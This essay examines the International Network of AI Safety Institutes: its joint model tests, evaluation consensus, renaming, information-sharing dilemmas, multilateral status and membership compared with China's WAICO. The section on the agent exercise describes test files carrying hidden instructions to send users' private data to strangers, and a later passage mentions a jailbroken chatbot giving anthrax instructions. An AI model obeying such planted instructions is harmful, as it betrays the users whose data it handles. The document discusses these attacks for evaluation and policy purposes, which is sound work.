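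Britain led a separate cybersecurity strand. It involved more than 130,000 prompts and 40 tasks for agents, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

**Agents.** The July 2025 exercise was the Network's largest up to that point. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on both of its strands. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models acted as agents with simulated tools, such as email and file readers, so no real money or data was at risk.

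The tasks came in three kinds:

- **A harmful request**, such as finding a fake passport. The agent passed if it refused.
- **A harmless request with a trap.** A file that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's private data to a stranger. The agent passed if it did the job and ignored the instruction.
- **A harmless request with a risk the user hadn't noticed**, such as posting a list of messages, one of which contained a password. The agent passed if it asked for clarification or left the password out.

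The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. These rates are far below those of the earlier exercise, and Seah and colleagues suggest that agents may be harder to make safe than chatbots. They may well be right, but the figures are weak evidence because the two exercises used different models and tasks. The agents' pass rates also mix safety with competence, since an agent could fail by refusing a harmless job or by being unable to use its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

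When the user's request was harmless, both models scored better on safety in Farsi than in English, even if a file contained a malicious instruction. Canada's researchers suspected that the models weren't good enough at Farsi to follow the hidden instructions, and expected them to become less safe in the language as they improved. If they were right, the Farsi safety scores could fall with the next release even if the developer doesn't change its safeguards.

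Automated judging got worse as the tasks became more complicated. One judge disagreed with people in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. A coin toss would disagree about half the time. Both judges tended to be too lenient, and they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so a government that wants to test models in these languages will still need people who speak them.

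In the cybersecurity strand, AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia's researchers ran two open-weight models on 119 capture-the-flag tasks, with ten attempts at each. They changed one setting at a time to see what affected the score. Most changes made little difference. For example, doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues warned that this finding might not hold for more capable models, and it soon became outdated as models improved.

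Their finding that the tests had faults has held up better. They found signs of a problem with the test machine in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. In one task, four of ten attempts failed only because the instructions gave a file the wrong name, but an institute that looked only at the final score would have attributed those failures to the model.

None of the exercises is known to have used an unreleased model. The pilot and the multilingual exercise used only models that anyone could already download. The larger agent in the July 2025 exercise was a closed model that the institutes don't name, but they cite its developer's statement about the languages it supports, which suggests it was already on sale. The members could therefore do most of this work without the access agreements that CAISI and AISI rely on.

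The members didn't share the work equally. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each member's published role and found that Singapore and Britain led and ran models in all three exercises, while Kenya and Canada had no documented model runs. Kenya's researchers wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation for the July 2025 exercise, but Singapore ran them and set the scoring rules. Kenya therefore influenced what the institutes tested but did not gain the means to repeat the test.

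Canada's similar position shows that money isn't the whole explanation. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from the documents whether either country wanted a larger role. They found no later joint test published by the Network as of October 2026, some 15 months after the exercise on agents.

### Agreement on how to test

In February 2026 the Network published eight areas of consensus. Its members agreed that evaluators should decide beforehand what a test is for, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat it, and choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use. Evaluators should also check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts, and report each evaluation separately. They should make their main findings clear to non-specialists and include estimates of uncertainty. They should also consider different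 languages and cultures.

Few scientists would object to any of this, but the members' own work doesn't always meet the standard. The main multilingual results came from a single run in each language. Nobody outside the Network can fully repeat the exercise on agents, because the report doesn't name the models. Both exercises came before the consensus text, so it is fairer to see the text as a list of lessons than as rules the members broke. The same gaps will be harder to excuse in a future joint test.

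The consensus text also lists five open questions:

- whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", meaning an account of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm
- what evaluators should give priority to when money, staff and time are short
- what information they should share
- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and filters, and not only the model inside it

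On the question about risk models, people at the San Diego meeting pointed out that evaluators also use ordinary benchmarks that measure no particular risk. This question is the most revealing because safety institutes might have been expected to agree that a test should relate to some harm.

The guidance document followed in July 2026 and is meant for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test AI models. The AI Security Institute summarises it in four parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, making evaluations comparable, drawing out a model's abilities, and running and documenting tests.

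The advice on comparability is that evaluators should pay attention both to the settings under which a model produces its answers and to the rules for scoring them. Suppose two institutes test the same model on 100 hacking tasks, and the model has a 20% chance of solving each task on each attempt. One institute allows a single attempt per task and reports about 20%. The other allows ten attempts, counts a task as solved if any of them works, and reports about 89%, assuming that the attempts are independent. Both have measured correctly, but a minister who saw only the two figures would think the model had become four times as dangerous. The institutes could avoid this by using the same rule or by publishing their rules next to their scores.

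On one of the cyber benchmarks in the July 2025 exercise, each model was inconsistent on about half the tasks, solving them in some attempts and failing them in others, so the choice of scoring rule would have greatly changed the result.

Three members have also published answers to some of the open questions. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to first identify the decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then start with quick tests. Singapore's institute recommends realistic conditions when testing whole systems, and Canada's institute addresses what evaluators should share.

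The United States has had more influence on these texts than its absence from the July 2025 exercise might suggest. NIST writes in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the consensus reflects many of CAISI's efforts, including a draft guide to automated benchmark tests. The Network's guidance of July 2026 also builds on a NIST publication. Even the exercise the Americans missed used CAISI's published version of one of the cyber benchmarks. An institute that shares useful drafts and code can influence a group's methods without formal authority, and the other members don't have to write their own from scratch.

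### Why "safety" left the name

When the Network changed its name in December 2025, the UK government said the change reflected the group's "evolving priorities" and its aim of keeping the science of measurement up to date with the technology. Narayan, the British AI minister, spoke about trust and the benefits of AI. These statements explain why the members wanted "measurement" in the name, but not why they removed "safety".

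They may also have dropped the word to keep the United States involved, and some circumstantial evidence supports this. The Trump administration had removed "safety" from its institute's name in June 2025, and the United States was absent from the joint test published the following month. The renamed institute, CAISI, then hosted the meeting that confirmed the Network's change of name. Two months later NIST presented CAISI's membership as a way to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and didn't mention safety as an aim of membership.

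However, there is no public evidence that the United States asked for the new name or threatened to leave the Network. American officials attended the Vancouver meeting in July 2025, when the Network still had its old name. According to MLex's *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*, the members agreed there to keep working together on AI safety research although their national approaches were diverging. Britain had dropped "safety" from its institute's name four months before the Americans did. MLex's *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* describes the Network's decision as part of this trend.

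The Network most likely changed its name because the old one no longer suited its two most influential members. Making participation easier for the Americans was probably an attraction, but the evidence doesn't show that the other members gave up the old name to keep the Americans in.

The new name fits what the Network now publishes. The joint tests in 2025 examined particular harms, such as fraud and help with violent crime, but the eight areas of consensus don't contain the word "safety". An institute could follow all of them without testing for anything dangerous, for example when measuring how accurately a model translates contracts. Better measurement still helps people who study dangerous models.

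### What the members could tell each other

AISI and CAISI know things about frontier models that the other members can't find out for themselves. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes a way to decide what they should pass on. She assumes the information would be useful to other members, and asks whether it belongs to a company and whether a leak could help somebody build a more capable model or do harm. If the answer to both questions is no, the institutes should share the information by default. If the answer is unclear, they should decide case by case. If the answer is yes, they should withhold the information from the Network for now, though they might still give it to a trusted ally.

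The table applies her approach to four kinds of information and adds what the public record shows.

| Information | Gain from sharing | Risk if it leaks | Known to be shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards, testing software and definitions of an AI incident | Less duplicated work and more comparable results | Low | Inspect, Moonshot, translated prompts and the guidance document |
| Test results after a model's release | A common view of the risks, including for members without early access | Developers may cooperate less, and rivals may learn which research is promising | Joint reports with hidden scores or model names, and the evaluations that institutes publish |
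| Detailed methods for drawing out dangerous abilities | More institutes could run the most serious tests | Criminals or hostile states could use the methods themselves | No exchange across the whole Network is publicly known |
| Results before release, detailed reports of break-ins at AI companies, and unreleased models | Time to prepare, and independent checks | Theft of a model, loss of developers' trust and help for rival states | Britain gave the US its early results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet; no exchange across the whole Network is publicly known |

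AISI could share different amounts of detail about the chatbot it persuaded to give instructions for making anthrax. It could tell the other members only that a widely used chatbot had failed, which would warn them to test similar products. It could describe the general method, so that they could build their own test. Or it could hand over the prompts that worked, which would let them check the result within minutes. More detail would be more useful to the other institutes, but also to an attacker if it leaked.

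Canada's institute recommends a similar distinction. It favours being as open as possible about a test's purpose and methods, but would withhold sensitive material on weapons and cyberattacks, as well as details of successful jailbreaks. It also wants to keep test questions out of later models' training data.

Sharing has drawbacks even when nothing leaks. Thurnherr points out that institutes that all use the same methods may all miss the same problem. If every member used Inspect with the same tasks, for example, an error in one task would affect ten sets of results that seemed to confirm each other. Some duplication is therefore worthwhile.

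Her framework is a good starting point, but it treats early warning mainly as a risk. She would hold back pre-release results because a leak could damage a company or help a rival state, but those results would also help other governments most. If AISI learns that a model due out in two weeks can break into well-defended networks, the other members need to know while their hospitals and power companies still have time to fix their systems. They don't need the model, the prompts or a description of how it works.

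A short warning of this kind would carry much less risk than a full report, although it would still reveal something about an unreleased product. Developers could agree to it in advance, perhaps with a rule that the institute does not name the company or the model. The Network has not announced such a system.

Without one, governments that already trust each other will probably continue to share sensitive information among themselves. Adan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the members might restrict methods for testing national security risks to institutes with existing intelligence-sharing relationships. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The restriction would reduce the risk of leaks, but the Network's other six members would have to wait for published results or negotiate their own arrangements.

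## Whether the Network counts as multilateral

The Network would still be multilateral in the simplest sense if Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States warned each other about dangerous models while the other six members waited for published results. Whether it would be multilateral in a more demanding sense depends on what the members owe one another.

### Two definitions

In 1990 the political scientist Robert Keohane defined multilateralism as "the practice of co-ordinating national policies in groups of three or more states". John Ruggie, in *Multilateralism* (1992), finds this definition too loose because it also covers arrangements most people would call the opposite of multilateral.

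His main example is the trade policy of Nazi Germany. From 1934 Hjalmar Schacht negotiated a separate deal with each trading partner, fixing the goods, quantities and prices. Germany often bought more than it sold, then made its partners spend the difference on German investments or overpriced German goods. The scheme involved far more than three states and could in principle have covered the world, but each deal applied only to the two countries that made it. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade agreement, two countries could also negotiate a tariff cut between themselves, but they had to offer the same cut to every other member.

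Ruggie therefore adds a condition. In his sense, a multilateral institution coordinates three or more states through general principles of conduct, which lay down what to do in a whole class of cases, whatever a particular member would prefer in a particular case. He thinks two things follow from this, which he calls indivisibility and diffuse reciprocity. Life in a block of flats offers an example of each idea:

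- **General principles.** A rule against loud music after eleven applies to every resident. If the caretaker instead judged each complaint by how much he liked the people involved, the building would have decisions but no general principle.
- **Indivisibility.** The residents wire the building so that smoke in one flat sets off the alarm in all of them. They have agreed to treat a fire in any flat as everyone's fire.
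- **Diffuse reciprocity.** Neighbours take in each other's parcels without keeping count, and expect the favours to even out roughly over the years. If each favour had to be repaid at once with an equal one, that would be specific reciprocity, which Ruggie associates with bilateral deals.

Ruggie insists that indivisibility is a social fact, not a technical one. A risk that can spread between countries is indivisible only if they treat it as shared.

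His definition doesn't require a large membership or a formal organisation. He finds elements of multilateralism in the Concert of Europe, through which five great powers worked to keep the peace on the continent after 1815. They made decisions by informal negotiation and consensus, and never specified how they would act together, but each was obliged to respond to aggression. By this standard, a ten-member group without a treaty could be fully multilateral.

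### Networks, clubs and treaty organisations

States can also cooperate through their separate parts. In *The Real New World Order*, Slaughter (1997) describes courts, regulators and other agencies that deal directly with their foreign counterparts, often under memoranda that their legislatures never debate. She calls this transgovernmentalism. A transgovernmental network is regular cooperation of this kind between the specialised agencies of several states, without a treaty. She considers such networks faster and more flexible than international organisations. In *A New World Order*, Slaughter (2004) argues that even in their existing form, these networks help countries converge on similar rules and comply with international agreements.

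In the study of international politics, a club is a small group of states that chooses its own members. Governments often turn to clubs when larger bodies can't agree. *New Multilateralism* (2021) describes the result as "a messier form of multilateralism" that is more promising than the deadlock in formal organisations would suggest.

Transgovernmental networks and clubs differ from treaty organisations, whose members have accepted obligations under international law. The founding treaty normally sets out how a state joins and leaves, who votes, who pays and what the staff may do. An agency in a transgovernmental network usually can't bind its state under international law, and a country outside a club has no procedure that entitles it to join.

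### The Network against the definitions

| Criterion | Does the Network meet it? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more states | Yes | Nine countries and the EU |
| Coordination of national policies | Partly | Shared testing methods, but no joint policy on access or release |
| General principles of conduct | Partly | Common advice for evaluators, but no firm duties for governments |
| Indivisibility | No | No agreed duty to warn or help another member |
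| Diffuse reciprocity | Partly | Unequal contributions to joint tests, but separate bargains over access |
| Transgovernmental network | Yes | Regular cooperation between agencies, without a treaty |
| Club | Yes, in how it admits members | No published route to membership |
| Treaty organisation | No | A mission statement that creates no legal duties |

In NIST's fact sheet for the November 2024 launch, American officials called the pilot the Network's "first multilateral testing exercise". Three institutes ran the pilot, the minimum under Keohane's definition. But even that definition fits the Network loosely, because most of the institutes carry out AI policy rather than decide it.

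The Network has general principles, but they are narrow. The eight areas of consensus that UK AISI published apply equally wherever a model is developed or tested, and they concern how evaluators should work. The members' only statement on how governments should treat each other is the founding mission statement, and its repeated "where appropriate" makes it a weak rule.

NIST says that CAISI will use the Network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests". That alone doesn't make the Network less multilateral, since governments pursued their own interests in GATT too. Ruggie's test is whether an agreed rule still applies when it becomes inconvenient, and so far the Network has hardly any rules that could inconvenience a government.

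The Network falls furthest short on indivisibility, because its members haven't agreed to treat a danger to one as a danger to all. The British government has argued that AI risks don't stop at national borders, but that is a claim about the technology. In September 2026 the White House wanted American testers to see new models before British testers did, and the Network's founding text didn't forbid this.

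The joint tests provide some evidence of diffuse reciprocity. Singapore's institute led work in all three and ran tasks that Kenya had written, with no known payment in return. Singapore may have done this partly to promote its own testing software, but it didn't require its partners to contribute equally. Access to unreleased models works much more like Schacht's system, at least in form, because each government negotiates for itself. Britain lobbied Washington, the EU's cybersecurity agency negotiated with Anthropic, and neither obtained anything for the Network's other members.

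Slaughter's description fits the Network better than either definition of multilateralism, with one important difference. The networks she describes consist largely of regulators who already enforce national laws on banks, securities or pollution. These regulators have some reason to keep their agreements, because each finds its own law easier to enforce when the others enforce theirs. Most AI safety institutes have no law to enforce, so cooperation gives them comparable test results but no additional power over the companies.

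The Network limits its membership. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul Statement and were potential members until an American announcement in September 2024 confirmed Kenya as the last member for the time being. The EU represents both countries indirectly. Anyone can still read the Network's guidance or use its members' published software, so outsiders mainly miss the chance to influence the texts.

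*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault et al., 2026), a draft study of a new Chinese-led body, compares 15 international AI arrangements. On its scale from 0 for a club to 1 for universal membership, the Network scores 0.25, the lowest of the 15. That seems about right. The study's claim that the Network admits members for their shared values is less convincing, because a test of shared democratic values would hardly have left out Germany and Italy. For formal organisation, the study awards one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. It gives the Network three points, but the Network's public texts support only two, for the charter and the membership.

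The Network can therefore be called "quasi-multilateral" in the exact sense that its members share general principles for measuring AI but bargain separately over who may examine a model and who is told about its dangers. The term is misleading if it suggests that the Network falls short of multilateralism only because it is small or young. The Concert of Europe was multilateral with only five members, and the Network won't acquire obligations just by getting older.

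Ruggie's history of the telegraph suggests why the members agreed on measurement first. In the mid-nineteenth century, a French clerk in Strasbourg wrote out each telegram from Paris and handed it across a table to a colleague from Baden, who translated it and sent it on. This cost everyone time and money, and adopting a common system mattered more than which one they chose. In 1865, states combined several European arrangements into the International Telegraph Union, which had common rules, a permanent secretariat and regular conferences. Ruggie finds that multilateral bodies are most common where states face this sort of coordination problem.

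Testing methods resemble telegraph codes in that two institutes that count successes differently both gain from a common rule, and neither loses much by changing. A government that shares access to a powerful model, however, gives up a head start. If Ruggie's account is right, the institutes should agree on scoring long before they agree on access.

### Five bodies with a longer record

Comparing the Network with older bodies helps show whether its missing features matter. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) names two very different bodies as precedents for an organisation that would set AI safety standards. They are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The table also includes the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks; the International Council for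 Harmonisation (ICH), which sets standards for testing medicines; and the Five Eyes intelligence partnership.

| Body | Members at the start | Members now | Source of authority | How its standards reached non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee, 1974 | Central banks and supervisors from about a dozen rich countries | 28 jurisdictions | Agreement among central bank governors | Other countries copied its rules, and international lenders assessed their banking supervision |
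| Financial Action Task Force, 1989 | 16, set up by the G7 | About 40 | A mandate from ministers | Regional partner bodies, inspections and public lists of countries with weak controls |
| ICH, 1990 | Regulators and industry groups from Europe, Japan and the US | More than 20 | Its members' own drug laws; since 2015 also an association under Swiss law | Drug companies followed its guidelines in order to sell in its members' markets |
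| Five Eyes, 1946 | Britain and the US | Five | Intelligence agreements, long kept secret | Mostly not at all, apart from selective arrangements with partners |
| IAEA, 1957 | More than 50 states | About 180 | A treaty | The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections even in some states outside the agency |

The Basel Committee most resembles the Network in form. In 1997, Slaughter described it as 12 central bank governors who met four times a year, followed their own rules and decided by consensus. Its decisions weren't legally binding, but its members carried them out at home and could cite the committee when arguing for change. In 1988 it agreed that banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. More than 100 countries eventually adopted a version of this rule, though most had no seat on the committee.

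Access to markets made this possible. A bank that wanted to do business in London or New York had good reason to meet the Basel standard, and its home government had good reason to help it. A company that ignored ICH's guidelines risked having to repeat an expensive drug trial before it could sell a medicine in the United States, Europe or Japan. When the Financial Action Task Force lists a country, foreign banks treat customers from that country as a higher risk, which can make ordinary payments slower and more expensive.

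The members could also turn an agreed standard into a domestic requirement, because they included banking supervisors, drug regulators and finance ministries. Their standards were specific enough for outsiders to check compliance, at least in part. All three bodies later admitted China, but the Basel capital rules and the Task Force's recommendations had spread widely before that. Many countries therefore followed rules they had no part in writing, which is a poor model of fairness even where the rules were useful.

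The Network has barely connected its work to its members' markets, although its members include the home of most of the leading developers and, in the EU, a very large group of customers. A company can ignore the Network's guidance and still sell its model in every member country. The guidance also has no equivalent of the 8% rule. It covers how evaluators should report the settings they used, but doesn't define which result would make a model too dangerous to release. The members also don't publish inspections of each other's work.

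The EU could change this more easily than the other members. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) explains that voluntary standards can become binding when policymakers refer to them in regulation. If the EU required developers to test their models by the Network's methods, those methods would apply to any company that wanted European customers, wherever it was based. This would work less well for open-weight models, because people can keep downloading and copying a model whose developer never enters the European market.

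The Network was only two years old in November 2026, and the Basel Committee took 14 years to agree its capital rule. But the Financial Action Task Force issued 40 recommendations within about a year of its creation. Its founders had told it what problem to solve, and its members had laws they could change. The comparison covers five bodies that were all successful or long-lived, so it can't show how often similar groups fail. It therefore identifies plausible causes without proving that they would work for AI.

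The Network might come to resemble Five Eyes if the closest allies within it did the sensitive work among themselves. Five Eyes members exchange secrets on a scale that a larger group probably couldn't match, but countries outside the partnership have little reason to adopt its judgements because they can't see the evidence.

Unlike the Network, the IAEA has inspectors and legal duties, but even the IAEA doesn't fully fit Ruggie's definition of multilateralism. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only voluntarily. Ruggie didn't expect real institutions to match his definition fully. Unequal duties can still support a useful inspection system, as long as the members have accepted some duties.

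### Whether the label matters

Whether the Network counts as multilateral doesn't affect the quality of a test. If a model can break into a hospital's computer systems, the hospital needs to fix them whether the institute that found out belongs to a club, a treaty organisation or neither. Wide adoption doesn't make a weak standard good, either. The Basel banking rules had spread around the world by 2008, when many banks that met them turned out to have far too little capital.

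The objection is strongest for tests that anyone can repeat. A sceptical government can download an open-weight model, run a published test and check the result. It can't do this when the test is classified or when only two institutes have seen the model, and some of the institutes' most valuable work is of this kind. In those cases the government has to trust the tester, so it will reasonably ask who controls the tester and whether the same rules would apply to a rival's model.

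Fort rates three possible groups of countries for setting AI safety standards. She rates a group of like-minded countries, the signatories of the Seoul Declaration, high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, by which she means broad involvement and the endorsement of all the relevant countries. She rates a globally inclusive group low on speed and expertise but high on legitimacy, and a group built around the United States and China in between on speed and legitimacy. These ratings are her judgements, not measurements, but they describe a real trade-off. If good testing were all that mattered, the like-minded group would clearly be the best choice.

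However, Fort also considers the like-minded group best suited to setting safety thresholds because its members have similar values and appetites for risk. That would make agreement easier, but legitimacy matters most for standards like thresholds. An institute can measure how often a model succeeds in an attack, but that measurement can't determine how much risk the people of Kenya or Brazil should accept from a model built in California.

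Calling the Network multilateral also affects what governments expect from it. No member has promised to warn another about a model able to attack its power grid, but a minister who hears that her country belongs to a multilateral safety network might expect such a warning. Her government would be wise to arrange other ways of learning about these models.

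## Who is in the Network, who is outside it, and how Western it is

Most governments don't belong to the Network, so they have to find other ways of learning about dangerous models. Its nine member countries and the EU have about 1.2 billion people, roughly one in seven of the world's population. Kenya is the only member in Africa, and there are none in Latin America, South Asia or the Middle East. China and India, which together have more than a third of the world's people, are not members.

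Critics usually call the Network Western. How accurate this is depends on whether they mean geography, military alliance with the United States, shared political values or a country's position in the AI supply chain.

### Four meanings of "Western"

Six members are Western by almost any definition: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other four are harder to classify.

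| Member | Geography | Military tie to the US | Political system | Position in the AI supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | East Asia | Treaty ally | Liberal democracy | Supplies equipment and materials for making chips |
| Republic of Korea | East Asia | Treaty ally | Liberal democracy | Makes much of the memory that AI chips need |
| Singapore | South-East Asia | Close partner, no defence treaty | Elections, but one party has governed since 1959 | Hosts data centres and chip factories |
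| Kenya | East Africa | "Major non-NATO ally", no defence guarantee | Competitive elections | Labels data and uses foreign models |

Geography rules out all four. Military alliance fits much better, since the United States has defence treaties with six of the other member countries, including Japan and Korea, and most EU states belong to NATO. Singapore lets American ships and aircraft use its bases. The United States named Kenya a major non-NATO ally in June 2024, a status that makes it easier to buy American weapons. Kenya's membership was confirmed three months later, when it had no institute to contribute. The timing suggests a diplomatic motive but doesn't prove one. The status can't explain much by itself, because the United States has also given it to Brazil, Egypt, Pakistan and Qatar, none of which is in the Network.

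Guey and colleagues classify the Network as "values-gated", meaning that it admits states that share certain values. Japan and Korea would pass a test of liberal democracy. Singapore, which restricts protest and the press, would have more trouble passing, yet it is one of the Network's most active members. If the members applied a values test, it wasn't strict.

If the Network selected its members by their importance to the AI supply chain, it would have to include China before Kenya. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) use "Global Majority" for countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have suffered social and economic marginalisation. They describe computing power, data and expertise as concentrated in the West, "with China as a notable exception". By their figures, China holds 69.7% of the world's AI patents and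 the United States 14.2%. Patents are a poor measure of who builds the best models, but China is widely accepted as one of the two leading producers of AI.

Kenya is mostly a supplier of labour to foreign AI developers and a customer of theirs. Workers in Nairobi labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI for less than two dollars an hour. *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the government signed a declaration with Anthropic on responsible AI, research and applications, days after the company had named Kenya in a report on threats. A government that depends on foreign developers in this way has different interests from one that hosts them, even if both belong to the same network.

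Of the four meanings, alliance with the United States describes the members best. "The United States, its allies and two close partners" would be more accurate than "Western", though less convenient. Japan and Korea bring their own languages and laws to the tests, so the Network's view isn't purely European and American. But the group is still aligned with the United States, which is probably what outside governments such as China's or Brazil's care about.

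### China's two bodies

China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. Six months later in Seoul, none of them signed the statement on safety science that led to the Network, so the group of participating countries had already narrowed before the Network existed.

China has no single government institute comparable to AISI, but two bodies partly fill the role. One is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presented itself at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the institutes. It is a coalition of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. Its best-known figures are Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the government on AI, and the computer scientist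 Andrew Yao.

The association mainly represents China in international discussions, and its members do the testing. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, has tested whether models help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and whether they deceive or replicate themselves. AISI looks for much the same dangers.

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is a smaller body, founded in 2024 with the city government's support. Its head is Zeng Yi, an AI researcher who has worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Renmin University. It publishes a set of safety tests called ForesightSafety Bench.

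The Beijing institute's staff also wrote much of two annual reports for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led organisation. The earlier one, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), lists the Network among American initiatives, as something the United States "promoted". The report objects to export controls and "zero-sum" thinking, and favours a global system centred on the United Nations.

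The second report, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), is more favorable to the Network. It describes the Network as a group formed by bodies from several countries and mentions its joint testing without criticism. It ranks crime, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing risks, and describes loss of control as poorly understood but potentially catastrophic. Its first recommendation, which is close to what the Network already does, is that countries coordinate their safety evaluations so that others can compare and review the results.

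Technical disagreement therefore doesn't explain why the Chinese bodies are outside the Network. It is harder to say whether either asked to work with the Network or received an offer. The Network has no published way to apply, so outsiders can't tell whether China never applied or the members refused its application.

Both sides seem to have been reluctant. The 2025 report preferred a UN system, and China went on to found its own organisation. American officials have presented CAISI's membership as a way to counter authoritarian influence, which suggests that they did not want a Chinese institute at the next meeting. The two governments have since arranged to discuss AI with each other separately.

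Specialists cooperate more easily when no government has to approve. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and Zeng led both reports together, and the contributors to the second include people from the British Standards Institution and SaferAI, a French non-profit. Such contact can produce a shared vocabulary, but it doesn't let Chinese and British testers run the same test on an unreleased model.

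### India, Brazil and the Gulf states

India announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025, two months after the Network's launch. Under its "hub and spoke" arrangement, the government's IndiaAI Mission chooses the projects, and universities and other partners carry them out. Early projects dealt with detecting deepfakes, reducing bias, protecting privacy and removing the effects of particular data from trained models. Weapons and cyberattacks were less prominent than they are at AISI or CAISI.

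Timing explains part of India's absence, because India had neither signed the Seoul statement nor set up an institute when the Network began. But Kenya had done neither and still joined, and Australia joined without an institute. Timing explains even less of India's absence by 2026, when the members were planning to meet at India's own AI summit. A general Indian dislike of Western-led groups can't be the whole reason either, because India belongs to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), whose members have declared their commitment to shared democratic values. The Network has admitted nobody since its launch, so India may have been too late to join.

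The Network's members have tested models in Telugu and Hindi, which hundreds of millions of Indians speak, even though no Indian institute is among them.

Brazil also belongs to GPAI and has joined the Chinese-led organisation, so it evidently doesn't think it has to choose. Its national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion up to 2028. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, calculate that less than 0.5% of this is for oversight and governance. That is at most about $21 million over the whole plan, less than AISI gets in six months.

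The Gulf states have money, energy and data centres. The United Arab Emirates has also trained its own Falcon family of language models, and Saudi Arabia has published principles on AI ethics that emphasise safety and reliability. Both are close partners of the United States, so they would be plausible members if "Western" is defined by alliances. Their absence suggests that a security relationship made a country easier to invite but didn't guarantee an invitation.

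### The organisation in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. According to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*, the signatories included twelve Asian and ten African countries, as well as Russia, Serbia, Belarus, Brazil, Venezuela and Cuba. The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026) names Egypt, Indonesia, Laos, Pakistan and Qatar among the signatories.

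Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). This brought the number of signatories to at least 37. China, Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil alone have nearly twice the combined population of the Network's members.

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes an agreement that creates an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. The organisation is to follow the purposes of the UN Charter and the principle of "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits". It aims to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

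Safety is one of WAICO's stated aims, but Chinese officials put more weight on development. The Foreign Ministry said it wanted to bridge the "AI divide" and that the proposal reflected the hopes of the Global South, according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). At the conference that followed the signing, President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, cooperation centres with groupings such as the African Union and the Arab League, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). A thousand training places a year is few for the whole developing world, but the Network has announced nothing similar.

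China has also promoted the organisation's openness. At the proposal stage, the diplomat Ma Zhaoxu said that any willing government could join and that the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines (Outlook Business, *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*). A month before the signing, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, repeated the welcome to "all parties" (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*). Eight new signatures within about two weeks suggest that the welcome was sincere.

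Governments had practical reasons to accept, and those of Kazakhstan and Ethiopia have little to do with testing dangerous models. Kazakhstan hopes to influence international standards and attract investment. It has offered to host WAICO's first meeting and wants a regional office in Astana. In a statement quoted in Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026), Ethiopia's technology ministry presented its signature as a commitment to digital transformation and cooperation.

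UN Secretary-General António Guterres also supported the signing and attended it. He told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to KBC (2026), Kenya's state broadcaster.

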